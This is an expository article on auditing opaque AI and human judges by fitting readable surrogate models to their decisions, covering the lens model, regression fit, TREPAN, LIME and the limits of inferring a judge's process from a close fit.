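# Auditing opaque AI judgments by regressing them on transparent surrogate models

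## Splitting a judgment into a modelled part and a residual

An opaque judge is a person or machine whose decisions outsiders can observe but whose reasoning they cannot. One way to audit such a judge is to fit a simple, readable model to its decisions, then study separately the part of each decision that the model reproduces and the part left over. Psychologists have modelled clinicians, forecasters and bail judges this way for some seventy years, and machine-learning researchers do much the same with neural networks, mostly under other names.

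Suppose a lender uses an AI system that gives every loan application a score from 0 to 100. An auditor cannot open the system. She has a few thousand past applications and their scores, and nothing else. After some work she finds that a short formula comes close to most of the scores:

predicted score = 50 + 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt − 6 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, debt is a percentage of income, and missed payments are counted over the last two years. Here is how the formula does on five applicants she had set aside.

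| Applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | System's score | Formula's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 46 | −6 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 0 | 50 | 48 | +2 |
| C | 55 | 16 | 0 | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| D | 80 | 8 | 2 | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| E | 75 | 8 | 0 | 80 | 76 | +4 |

The lender and the figures are invented, but Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, fitted a closely related formula to the credit decisions of five language models.

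The AI system in the example is the *judge*, meaning whoever or whatever makes the judgments under study. Income, debt and missed payments are *cues*, observable features of a case that a judge might use. The *criterion* is the true outcome that the judgment ought to track, here whether the applicant repays. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster, who has to infer tomorrow's weather (the criterion) from today's temperature and rainfall (fallible cues).

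The auditor's formula is a *surrogate*, a transparent model of the judge's outputs that may or may not be a good model of the criterion. The *residual*, shown in the last column of the table, is the judge's output minus the surrogate's prediction for the same case. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces the judge's outputs on cases not used to fit it.

### An equation that cannot fail

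Write f(x) for the judge's output on a case x, and g(x) for the surrogate's prediction. Then

f(x) = g(x) + [f(x) − g(x)]

The right-hand side adds g(x) and then subtracts it, so the equation holds for every judge, every case and every g. It would hold even if g gave every applicant a score of 7, though the bracketed term would then contain nearly everything of interest. For applicant A, the auditor's formula gives 40 = 46 − 6 and the constant gives 40 = 7 + 33. The fact that both sums are correct is not evidence of anything about the lender's system.

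For the split to be useful, the surrogate must be readable and faithful, and the residual must be open to examination. A surrogate is readable if a person can take in all of it and see what each cue contributes. If it isn't faithful, it describes something other than the judge. Applicant A scored six points below what the three cues predict. The auditor can treat that −6 as a lead if she can pull the file, compare it with other applications that fell short by a similar amount, and perhaps submit an altered copy. Otherwise, she knows only how far off her formula was. The residual may come from something in the covering letter, since x stands for the whole application and g uses only three features of it.

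A surrogate can reproduce a model's judgments exactly and still be hard to read. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, cites Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to compile any random forest or boosted ensemble (models that combine the outputs of many decision trees) into a single tree that behaves identically. The residual is then zero for every possible case, but even the smallest equivalent tree may be too large to read. More often, the auditor has to trade fidelity against readability. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) formulates this choice as an optimization with a term for faithfulness, a term for simplicity (how many cues, how deep a tree, how many rules) and a factor λ that sets their relative weight. No theorem gives the right λ, which depends on who has to read the surrogate and what they will do with it.

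### Regression, R² and held-out cases

Regression is the usual way to find the weights in a formula like the auditor's. She picks the cues and the form of the model, here a constant plus a weighted sum. Any set of weights gives a residual for each past application, and ordinary least-squares regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling, and it makes one residual of ten points count as much as a hundred residuals of one point.

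R² turns the total into a measure of fit. Take the five applicants above. Their scores average 60, and the squared distances of the scores from that average add up to 1,000. This is how badly someone would do who ignored the cues and guessed 60 every time. The squared residuals add up to 36 + 4 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 88. Then

R² = 1 − 88/1,000 = 0.912

and the formula has removed about 91 percent of the squared error of the constant guess. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate matches every score. An R² of 0 means that it does no better than the average.

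Least squares also ensures that, on the cases used for fitting, the residuals average zero and have no linear correlation with any of the cues, as long as the formula includes a constant. The variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is therefore exactly the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the residuals. This is why R² is often called the share of variance that a model "explains", although it only describes how the variance divides arithmetically in a sample of cases.

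A high R² is easy to get on the cases used for fitting. With five applicants and five adjustable numbers, regression can almost always match all five scores exactly, whatever the cues are. To avoid this problem, an auditor can fit the weights on one set of applications, freeze them, and compute R² on a held-out set. The held-out R² is negative if the frozen formula predicts worse than the average score would.

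*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a 1955 study in which Hammond, an American psychologist, ran this check. Ten clinicians had estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a linear model to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients, using four features of the responses as cues, and predicted the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and estimate was 0.85. Its square, about 0.72, is comparable to R² but can be a little higher, because a correlation ignores any constant error in the level or spread of the predictions.

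Human judges complicate this analysis because they may answer differently when they see the same case again. Dhami and Ayton allowed for this in their study of bail decisions, which Dhami and Mumpower use as their worked example of the method. The study gave 81 British judges 41 hypothetical cases that varied on nine cues. Seven of the cases were held out to test the fitted models, and seven were duplicates that showed how often a judge repeated a decision. The duplicates were needed to distinguish a judge's inconsistency from a defect in the model of that judge.

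R² suits numerical scores. For yes-or-no judgments, auditors often use the AUC instead, which is the probability that the surrogate ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Some researchers use "fidelity" to mean the average error. *ExplainReduce* (2025) does so, and notes that lower fidelity is then, "somewhat paradoxically", better. All these measures compare only the models' outputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) proposes four tests and ranks agreement of outputs as the least strict. The second test checks whether two models respond alike when an experimenter deletes parts of the input, and the two strictest need access to the models' internals.

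### Three targets for a regression

The auditor's formula predicts the system's scores. She could have used the same cues and software to predict something else, and the result would have looked much the same, but she would have been answering a different question.

She could have regressed the *criterion* on the cues, using records of which borrowers repaid. That gives a model of credit risk. It may be useful, and it may even beat the lender's system, but it describes borrowers and contains no information about how the system treats them. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, calls such models actuarial. He contrasts them with what he calls bootstrapping models, which come from regressing a judge's own predictions on the cues. (This bootstrapping has nothing to do with the statistical technique of resampling data.)

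Regressing the *judge's outputs* on the cues yields the surrogate. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, set the two problems next to each other, and the formal difference is one symbol. To learn a readable predictor, choose the g that minimizes the average of S(g(x), y), where y is the true answer and S is some measure of error. To fit a surrogate, minimize the average of S(g(x), f(x)). The black box's output has taken the place of the truth. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the pair as regressions on the same k cues:

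judgment = β<sub>s,1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>s,k</sub>X<sub>k</sub> + ε<sub>s</sub>

criterion = β<sub>e,1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>e,k</sub>X<sub>k</sub> + ε<sub>e</sub>

The X's are the cues, β<sub>s</sub> are the judge's weights, β<sub>e</sub> are the environment's weights, and each ε is a residual. The lens model equation describes how well the two regressions match. An auditor who has the judgments but not the outcomes can still fit the top line, though it cannot show on its own whether the judge is accurate. This is useful in lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

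When the judge is a neural network, a researcher with access to its interior can also use its *internal activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, as the target. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicts the similarity between a language model's internal states for two words. Two of its five predictors come from the model's own responses in word-association tasks, and the other three come from other language models. A *probe* instead predicts some property of the case from the activations. For instance, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses regressions on activations to predict places and dates. The loan auditor can do neither because she sees only applications and scores.

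### Two lineages

The psychological line begins with Egon Brunswik's work on perception. He held that a perceiver never has direct access to an object's size or distance, only to cues that are each somewhat unreliable. He pictured these cues as a lens between the object and the perceiver, an image that Kaufmann and colleagues trace to his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik's student Hammond applied the lens model to clinical judgment, proposing to treat the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model". The name *policy capturing* came from Lackland Air Force Base in Texas, where researchers wanted to assign recruits to jobs so as to get the most value for the Air Force. Nobody knew how valuable each person would be in each job, but the job counsellors' assignments were presumably better than random. The researchers therefore decided to regress the counsellors'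 decisions on the recruits' characteristics and fill in the missing values from the fitted equation. Joe Ward, one of those involved, gives this account in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). Tom Stewart, another contributor, prefers the term "judgment analysis".

In machine learning, this approach began with attempts in the 1990s to extract rules from trained neural networks. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* recounts that an influential 1995 list of criteria for such rules, by Andrews and colleagues, put fidelity to the network first. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. Such a model is now called a *global surrogate* if it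 covers the whole range of cases, and a *local surrogate* if it holds only near one case. *Distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, has the same structure, but the small model is often another neural network and no easier to read. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, combine distillation with readable surrogates by using trees that divide the cases into regions by readable rules. Related hybrid models divide the caseload instead of the judgment, with a rule list deciding the cases it can handle and a black box deciding the rest. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also lists surrogates in its guidance (*Annexe 3*) as understandable proxies for opaque systems.

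For decades the two lines had little to do with each other, and their vocabularies show it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, a study that applies Brunswik's lens to language models, includes a table of equivalents. These are the entries that matter most for surrogates:

| Psychology | Machine learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| cue | input feature | an observable property of the case |
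| criterion, state of the world | ground truth, label, target | the correct answer |
| policy capturing, judgment analysis | behavioural surrogate model | a regression of the judgments on the cues |
| cue utilization | feature attribution, feature importance | how strongly a cue influences the judgment |
| achievement | accuracy | how well the judgments track the correct answer |

Laubrock's second list, of words that both fields use in different senses, is more useful for avoiding mistakes. Psychologists use "policy" for a way of weighting cues, while computer scientists use it for the behaviour rule of a reinforcement-learning agent. "Model" may mean the network or the regression that describes it. "Criterion" has at least three senses: Brunswik's true outcome, the threshold at which a judge switches from no to yes, and the error function that a programmer minimizes in training. Laubrock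 uses "criterion" only for the threshold and calls the true outcome the state of the world. "Surrogate" could be added to the list, since in *Surrogate Fidelity* it means an open language model that stands in for a closed one, and the open model is itself far too complicated to read.

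## Fitting a transparent model to an AI system's judgments

Before she had a formula, the loan auditor had to decide which features to record, which applications to use, what form of output to collect and what kind of model to fit. Each choice affects what ends up in the residual. Engineers also fit surrogates, but usually for speed, whereas an auditor needs one she can understand. In simulation work, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a surrogate is a fast emulator of a slow simulator, and it may be just as opaque.

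### Choosing and coding the cues

A program can copy income and debt straight from a loan form, but extracting cues from free text is harder. Having a person read every document and fill in a coding sheet is slow, and searching for particular words is crude, so researchers now often give the job to a language model, with a codebook that defines each cue. Weller and Barkett did this for 1,000 decisions on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. GPT-5.4-mini marked each case on 45 yes-or-no features, in nine families such as delay and counsel, using a codebook derived from the case law.

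The coder's own opinions can get into the cues. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 21 language models that judge which of two responses is better. Each model also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Surrogates built on a judge's own attribute ratings predicted about 82 percent of its choices, and surrogates built on one shared set of ratings did about as well. The choice of coder therefore hardly affected overall fidelity, but it mattered more for particular attributes. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5 percent of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from coin flips. An auditor who relies on a single model to rate factual accuracy should at least have a second coder check a sample.

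The auditor then has to turn the cues into numbers. A categorical cue such as housing status becomes several columns of zeros and ones, one for each possible value (*one-hot* coding). Standardizing a column means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts the weights on a common scale, so that a weight originally measured per thousand dollars can be compared with one measured per missed payment.

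All this coding should be done in the auditor's copy of the data, so that the judge sees each case as it normally arrives. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, cite evidence that the weight people give a cue can change with how it is presented. They also cite advice to give age in years instead of as "young" or "old". A language model might well be sensitive to presentation too.

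A surrogate's cues limit which behaviour it can represent. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". If the cues record only which patches of the image are present, no surrogate built on them can represent what the model is doing.

### Choosing the cases

The simplest source of cases is an archive of real applications. These preserve the natural correlations between cues, which makes them realistic but can make it hard to identify which cues the system uses. If high earners nearly always have low debts, for example, a system that looks only at income and one that looks only at debt will give similar scores, and it will be hard to tell them apart by regression.

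A factorial design solves this problem by combining every level of each cue with every level of the others, which removes the correlations between cues. As Dhami and colleagues explain, Brunswik objected that such designs "untie" variables that belong together and produce cases that could not exist. He also held that judges have adapted to their environment, so their behaviour on impossible cases may be a poor guide to their behaviour on real ones. His alternative was *representative design*, which ideally means drawing cases at random from the population of interest. The rule behind it, as Hammond (1998) states in *Representative Design*, is that results generalize only to the kinds of circumstances the researcher sampled.

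However, representative cases are statistically inefficient. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, considers a graduate admissions committee that weighs test scores against grades. Applicants who are strong on both or weak on both reveal nothing about the relative weights, because any weighting ranks them the same way. The most informative applicants would be one with a perfect test score of 1600 and a grade average of zero, and another with the minimum score of 400 and perfect grades, but both are absurd. McClelland suggests keeping constructed cases within plausible limits, or adding a few plausible extremes to a random sample. A researcher can also give typical cases more weight in the regression.

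Even Brunswik's own followers often used factorial designs. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies, including 74 in Brunswik's tradition, of which 32 used real cases and 42 used constructed ones. At least 33 of the 42 were factorial, and none of the 33 screened out unrealistic combinations. It is unclear how much harm this did. Of nine studies that compared the two kinds of cases, six found differences in the captured policies and three did not. In the most striking example, seven livestock experts rating pigs appeared to use 9 to 11 cues on constructed pigs and fewer than three on real ones. But the real set was only eight photographs, and no regression can estimate 11 separate weights from eight cases, so the difference may be due more to the small number of photographs than to how the experts judged. In another of the nine studies, real and constructed cases gave different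 weights for two cues, but both sets of weights predicted new judgments equally well.

McClelland argues for efficiency largely because busy professionals have limited patience. An auditor of an AI system can usually run thousands of real cases, so she has less need for extreme ones, unless two cues are so closely correlated that one almost never varies without the other in real cases. Absurd cases are also riskier with an AI system, because it will usually score them like any others, whereas a human expert may dismiss the task as silly.

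*Left Leaning Models* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate economic policy, uses constructed scenarios. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) instead starts with real complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 versions that crossed the writer's apparent age, education, social class and type of area, with instructions to preserve every fact. This design makes the social cues independent of one another and of the facts, while the facts still come from real disputes. Its weak point is the rewriting, because a model might change more than the writer's voice.

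### Collecting the outputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one answer per case is a noisy measurement. *Left Leaning Models* put every scenario to the models 100 times, for a total of 64,000 observations. Layout can also affect the answer. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, and showed every pair in both orders and with the attributes in two different orders.

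A score carries more information than a yes or no. If the auditor can see the probability p that a system assigns to "yes", she can convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The choice of scale affects which residuals look large. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, though the change in probability is a tenth as big.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways to fit a linear surrogate. A surrogate fitted to probabilities is easy to read but can predict values below 0 or above 1. One fitted to log-odds avoids this, but its weights describe changes in log-odds, which are further removed from the decision. The third option passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped function that keeps the output between 0 and 1, but the weights then don't translate directly into changes in probability.

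Asking for a score can also change the judgment. Dhami and colleagues criticize a study in which physicians rated their likelihood of prescribing a drug on a continuous scale, although in practice they either prescribe it or don't. If a system normally answers yes or no, repeating the question and counting the answers is safer than asking for a rating.

### A worked example with four cues

In one of Freedman and Toni's tasks, a language model chooses which of two drugs will give the best five-year patient outcome. Each drug has a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, coded −1, 0 and 1. The researchers kept only pairs in which each drug was better on at least one attribute, which makes them informative in McClelland's sense. They used 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing, and asked for three answers to every version of a problem.

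Their surrogate is a logistic regression. Let p be the probability that the model chooses drug A, and let each d be A's level minus B's level on one attribute. Then

log(p/(1 − p)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>d<sub>efficacy</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>d<sub>adherence</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>d<sub>safety</sub> + β<sub>4</sub>d<sub>durability</sub>

The weights below are invented, but they follow the order of importance that Freedman and Toni found for GPT-5-mini.

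| Cue | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.6 | +1.6 |
| Adherence | medium | low | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Safety | low | high | −2 | 1.1 | −2.2 |
| Durability | medium | low | +1 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

The contributions add up to 0.4. With a constant of 0.1, the log-odds are 0.5, so p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.5</sup>) = 0.62. The surrogate predicts that the model will choose A about 62 percent of the time.

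Suppose the model chose A once in three tries. The residual is 0.33 − 0.62 = −0.29. If the true probability were 0.62, the share of A's in three tries would have a standard deviation of 0.28, so a residual of this size could easily be due to chance. If the model chose A 33 times in 100, the residual would be the same but the standard deviation would be only 0.05, and chance would be a very poor explanation. Perhaps the model treats low safety as disqualifying, however good the drug is otherwise, which a weighted sum of differences cannot express.

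Freedman and Toni's surrogates matched 80.4 percent of the models' choices on held-out problems, averaged across all models and main tasks. Fitting the weights improved the match. A rule that gave the four attributes equal weight did 11 percent worse, and a rule that picked the option that was better on more attributes did 17 percent worse.

### Model classes

With 45 cues instead of four, ordinary regression becomes unstable. If two cues nearly always occur together, it may give one a huge positive weight and the other a huge negative weight. *Ridge* regression, which Weller and Barkett used in its logistic form, discourages this by minimizing

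fitting error + α(β<sub>1</sub>² + … + β<sub>k</sub>²)

A larger α pulls the weights closer to zero. Unlike ordinary least squares, ridge leaves some linear correlation between the residuals and the cues on the fitting data, and this correlation is strongest for the cues with the largest weights. If an audit finds a weak correlation between the residuals and income, it might come from the penalty alone.

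Other readable models make different trade-offs.

| Model | Prediction g(x) | What the reader inspects | What it tends to leave in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic if g is the log-odds) | β<sub>0</sub> + Σ β<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> | one weight per cue | curves, thresholds and interactions |
| Rule list | y<sub>k</sub>, where k is the first rule whose condition x meets | the rules, from the top down | gradual effects |
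| Decision tree | c<sub>m</sub>, where m is the leaf that x reaches | a path of questions | gradual effects, unless the tree is large |
| Additive model with pairs | β<sub>0</sub> + Σ f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) + Σ f<sub>jk</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>) | a graph per cue and a heat map per pair | interactions of three or more cues, and of pairs left out |

A *rule list* might read: if the applicant missed three or more payments, reject; otherwise, if debt exceeds 40 percent of income, reject; otherwise approve. Each rule is simple, but it applies only to cases that no earlier rule decided, which makes long lists harder to read than they look.

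A *decision tree* tests a condition at each branch and assigns one prediction to each leaf, so it can represent the rule "low safety is disqualifying" with a single split. But it can only approximate a steady rise in score with income, using a series of steps. Burkart and Huber note that the usual algorithms build trees from the top down and never revise an earlier split.

A *generalized additive model* replaces each weight with a curve f<sub>j</sub> learned from the data. The score can then rise with income up to a point and level off. Adding a few pairwise terms lets the effect of debt depend on income. The terms must be few because each one is read from its own heat map, and 20 cues make 190 possible pairs, which is too many for anyone to study. The Distill-and-Compare audits of risk scores used models of this kind.

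### TREPAN

Each split in a decision tree divides the cases, so the lowest splits are based on very few. Craven and Shavlik saw that this problem goes away when the tree is fitted to a neural network, because the network can label as many new cases as the algorithm generates.

At each node of the tree, TREPAN generates cases that satisfy all the splits above it, asks the network to classify them, and chooses the next split from at least 1,000 cases. It first expands the node with the largest value of

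reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node. A node with 40 percent of the cases and 90 percent agreement scores 0.04. A node with only 10 percent of the cases but 50 percent agreement scores 0.05, so it goes first. The splits can take an "m-of-n" form, for example "at least two of these three: low income, high debt, a missed payment".

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets, limiting each tree to 15 internal nodes. The trees agreed with the network on 85.7 percent of test cases for a DNA task, the lowest rate, and 95.9 percent for votes in Congress, the highest. On another DNA task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes, while those from a standard algorithm trained on the true labels had 155 and were slightly less accurate. The networks had a single layer of hidden units, so these figures don't indicate how closely a small tree can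 match a modern language model.

TREPAN generates cases by drawing each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data. This loses most of the correlations between features, the same flaw Brunswik saw in factorial designs. As a result, TREPAN may use many queries on applicants who could not exist.

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes later variants that prune the network's inputs first, use fuzzy splits or substitute another tree-building algorithm. TREPAC, the algorithm in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), uses learning theory to calculate how many cases it needs for a statistical guarantee on the tree's error. The paper includes a case study of gender bias in BERT-based language models. Such guarantees cover only new cases from the same source as the queries, so auditors still need to choose the queries well.

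### Measuring fidelity

To measure how closely the surrogate matches the AI system's numerical scores, the auditor can use the held-out R² or the average squared error. For yes-or-no judgments, the auditor can use the share of held-out cases on which the two agree, but a useless surrogate can score well on this measure if the system nearly always gives the same answer. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 percent of applicants good risks, so a surrogate that called everyone a bad risk would agree with it 94.5 percent of the time. That surrogate's AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, while Weller and Barkett's regression reached 0.930.

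*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses the F<sub>1</sub> score for the same purpose. The score combines the fraction of the surrogate's yeses that the judge agrees with and the fraction of the judge's yeses that the surrogate finds. *NN2Rules* (2022) also measures agreement on only the cases that the network got wrong. This check suits audits well because a surrogate that fits well everywhere except on the errors is not much use for understanding them.

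Weller and Barkett used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into five parts, fits on four and tests on the fifth, rotating until each part has served as the test. All versions of one case should go into the same part, because a complaint is hardly a new case if 35 other versions of it are in the fitting data. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* went further, reserving 1,000 complaints before any model had rewritten or scored them and running the final analysis on them only once.

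### Local surrogates and LIME

All the surrogates so far are global. The appeal of a local surrogate is that even a complicated judge may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. For a case x, it looks for the readable model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g)

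where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity and L is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ π<sub>x</sub>(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy of x, and z′ lists which parts of the original it still contains. D measures the distance between x and z, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ gets 0.02. To explain the classification of an email, LIME deletes words at random and records the classifier's probability for each altered version. It then selects a small number of words and fits their coefficients by least squares.

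Fitting a transparent model can expose faults that accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME's explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

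The fitted surrogate depends on σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found that the surrogate can degenerate as σ approaches zero, even though a smaller neighbourhood should be easier to match.

A bigger problem for an audit of residuals is that LIME fits a new surrogate g<sub>x</sub> for every case, and for a classifier with several classes, it fits one per class for each case. A thousand applicants therefore get a thousand surrogates, and each applicant has a different residual under each one. The residual from an applicant's own surrogate is a poor one to study, because that surrogate gives the most weight to matching her score.

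Suppose the lender's system takes six points off everyone from a certain district. A global surrogate built on income, debt and missed payments predicts scores about six points too high for these applicants, and the auditor can find the pattern by sorting the residuals by district. Now suppose she instead fits a local surrogate to each applicant by varying the same three cues and leaving the address unchanged. Every altered copy of an applicant from the district loses the same six points, so the penalty becomes part of the constant in that applicant's formula. The residuals are then close to zero and don't reveal the penalty.

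## What a close fit does and does not show

A held-out R² of 0.91 means that the auditor's formula and the lender's system give similar scores to applicants like those in the sample. It does not show that the system adds up income, debt and missed payments in roughly the way the formula does. Psychologists warned against that inference as early as 1960, and most of their reasons also apply to software.

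### Paramorphic representation

Hoffman (1960) took the word "paramorphic" in his title, *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which a mineralogist can tell apart with optical tests. Hoffman thought that a regression describes a judge the way the formula describes the mineral. It is accurate at its own level and good for prediction, but it does not reveal the structure underneath.

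He gave a simple example with two cues, X and Y:

judgment = X + Y

judgment = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the two equations give the same judgment whenever X + Y is not negative. One judge might add, while another squares, multiplies and takes a root, and no number of judgments could show which judge was which. Similarly, two programs with different code can give the same outputs.

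Hoffman's data raise the same difficulty. Two people judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine cues, then judged the same profiles again some days later so that Hoffman could correct for inconsistency. After the correction, a linear model fitted Judge 15's judgments perfectly but left about 18 percent of the variance in Judge 18's unexplained. Hoffman also asked both judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. Judge 18's points agreed well with the regression weights, but Judge 15's differed considerably on three of the nine cues. So the judge whose judgments looked perfectly linear described the linear policy less accurately. Judge 15 may have had poor insight, or may have been doing something else that happened to come out linear, and the fit would be equally good in either case.

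### Weak inference

An auditor can then fit several kinds of model and see which fits best. Hoffman did this with a psychologist who claimed to judge sociability by a complex policy, in which scores near the average hardly counted and some cues mattered only in pairs. A model built from that description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think they are more complex than they are.

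However, the wrong model can fit better in such a comparison. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) invented the following judgments, which contain no error.

| | First cue = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cue = 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Second cue = 2 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Second cue = 3 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

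The rule behind the table is multiplicative:

judgment = 30 + (first cue − 6) × (4 − second cue)

Least squares gives the linear surrogate 15 + 2 × first cue + 1.5 × second cue, and its predictions correlate 0.930 with the judgments. In this formula, each step up in the second cue adds 1.5 points in every case. But in the table, a step up adds five points when the first cue is 1 and subtracts two when it is 8. An auditor who relied on the formula would get the direction of the second cue's effect wrong in a quarter of the cases.

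The multiplicative model that researchers were using at the time did even worse, with a correlation of 0.899, although the data are perfectly multiplicative. It assumes that each cue's natural zero matches the zero on its recorded scale, but the first cue's natural zero here is at 6. In Birnbaum's other example, the effects of two cues simply add, but each effect grows by one point every time its cue doubles. The multiplicative model had a correlation of 0.998 with those data, compared with 0.933 for the linear additive model, because a straight line cannot fit an effect that grows this way. An additive model with curves would fit these data exactly, but it would need a pairwise term to fit the table above.

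The same happens with real data. Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, fitted an additive model to each of five experiments in which the effects of the cues were demonstrably not additive. The correlations between model and data ranged from 0.964 to 0.9997. In one experiment, people judged the average greyness of two chips. If the effects had been additive, the gap between the judgments for a light and a dark left-hand chip would have been the same whatever the right-hand chip was. But the gap varied by more than two to one, and the additive model still correlated 0.983 with the data.

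Anderson explains that any halfway plausible model predicts low judgments for low values and high judgments for high ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation. He and Shanteau reported similar cases in *Weak inference with linear models*, including some in which the effect of one cue reversed direction depending on the value of another. He recommends measuring how the model and the data disagree, and plotting the judgments cue by cue.

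A poor fit also needs interpretation. The greyness judgments came from people who assigned numbers freely, and the additive pattern appeared when people used a rating scale instead. Anderson therefore accepted that the misfit came from how people reported their judgments, not from how they combined the chips. A curve that an auditor finds in an AI system's scores might likewise come from the scale on which the system reports.

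The choice of models to compare also matters. Birnbaum mentions a 1971 comparison in which the linear model fitted better than the multiplicative one for all 29 clinicians judging patients from a personality test. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* later reanalysed judgments based on the same test and found that models that account for how widely a patient's scores are scattered fitted better than the linear model. It argues that earlier researchers missed the nonlinearity because they lacked good nonlinear models to compare.

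### When the process does not matter

Hoffman did not think any of this was a reason to give up regression. He thought models exist to predict one set of events from another and to suggest further tests, and that they need not resemble what goes on inside the judge. A mortgage broker who wants to know what score a client will get can use the auditor's formula without caring how the lender's system works. A formula can also be useful for predicting outcomes even if no judge weighs the evidence the way it does. In an example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a sum that gave equal weight to applicants' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their colleges correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, while the admissions committee's own judgments correlated 0.19.

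An auditor can also establish that a system relies on a cue without knowing how. If the law forbids a lender to consider age, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in age. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the system relies on age, whether or not it uses a weighted sum.

The converse does not hold, because a cue with a weight of zero can still have a strong effect. If the first three columns are removed from Birnbaum's table, so that the first cue runs from 4 to 8, linear regression gives the second cue a weight of exactly zero. But raising that cue from 1 to 3 adds four points at one end of the table and subtracts four at the other.

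### Correlated cues

Suppose a lender may legally consider the length of an applicant's credit history but not the applicant's age. Older people have usually had more time to borrow, and in this lender's files the two cues correlate at 0.95. One system's score is a linear function of credit history length alone, and another's is a linear function of age alone. Their scores also correlate at 0.95, because rescaling either variable doesn't change the correlation. If the lender uses the unlawful system and the auditor fits a surrogate on credit history alone, she will get an R² of 0.95², or about 0.90. That is almost as good as the formula she started with, but the surrogate describes a lawful policy that the lender isn't using. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, warns more generally that an explanation can reach high fidelity while using entirely different features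 from the model.

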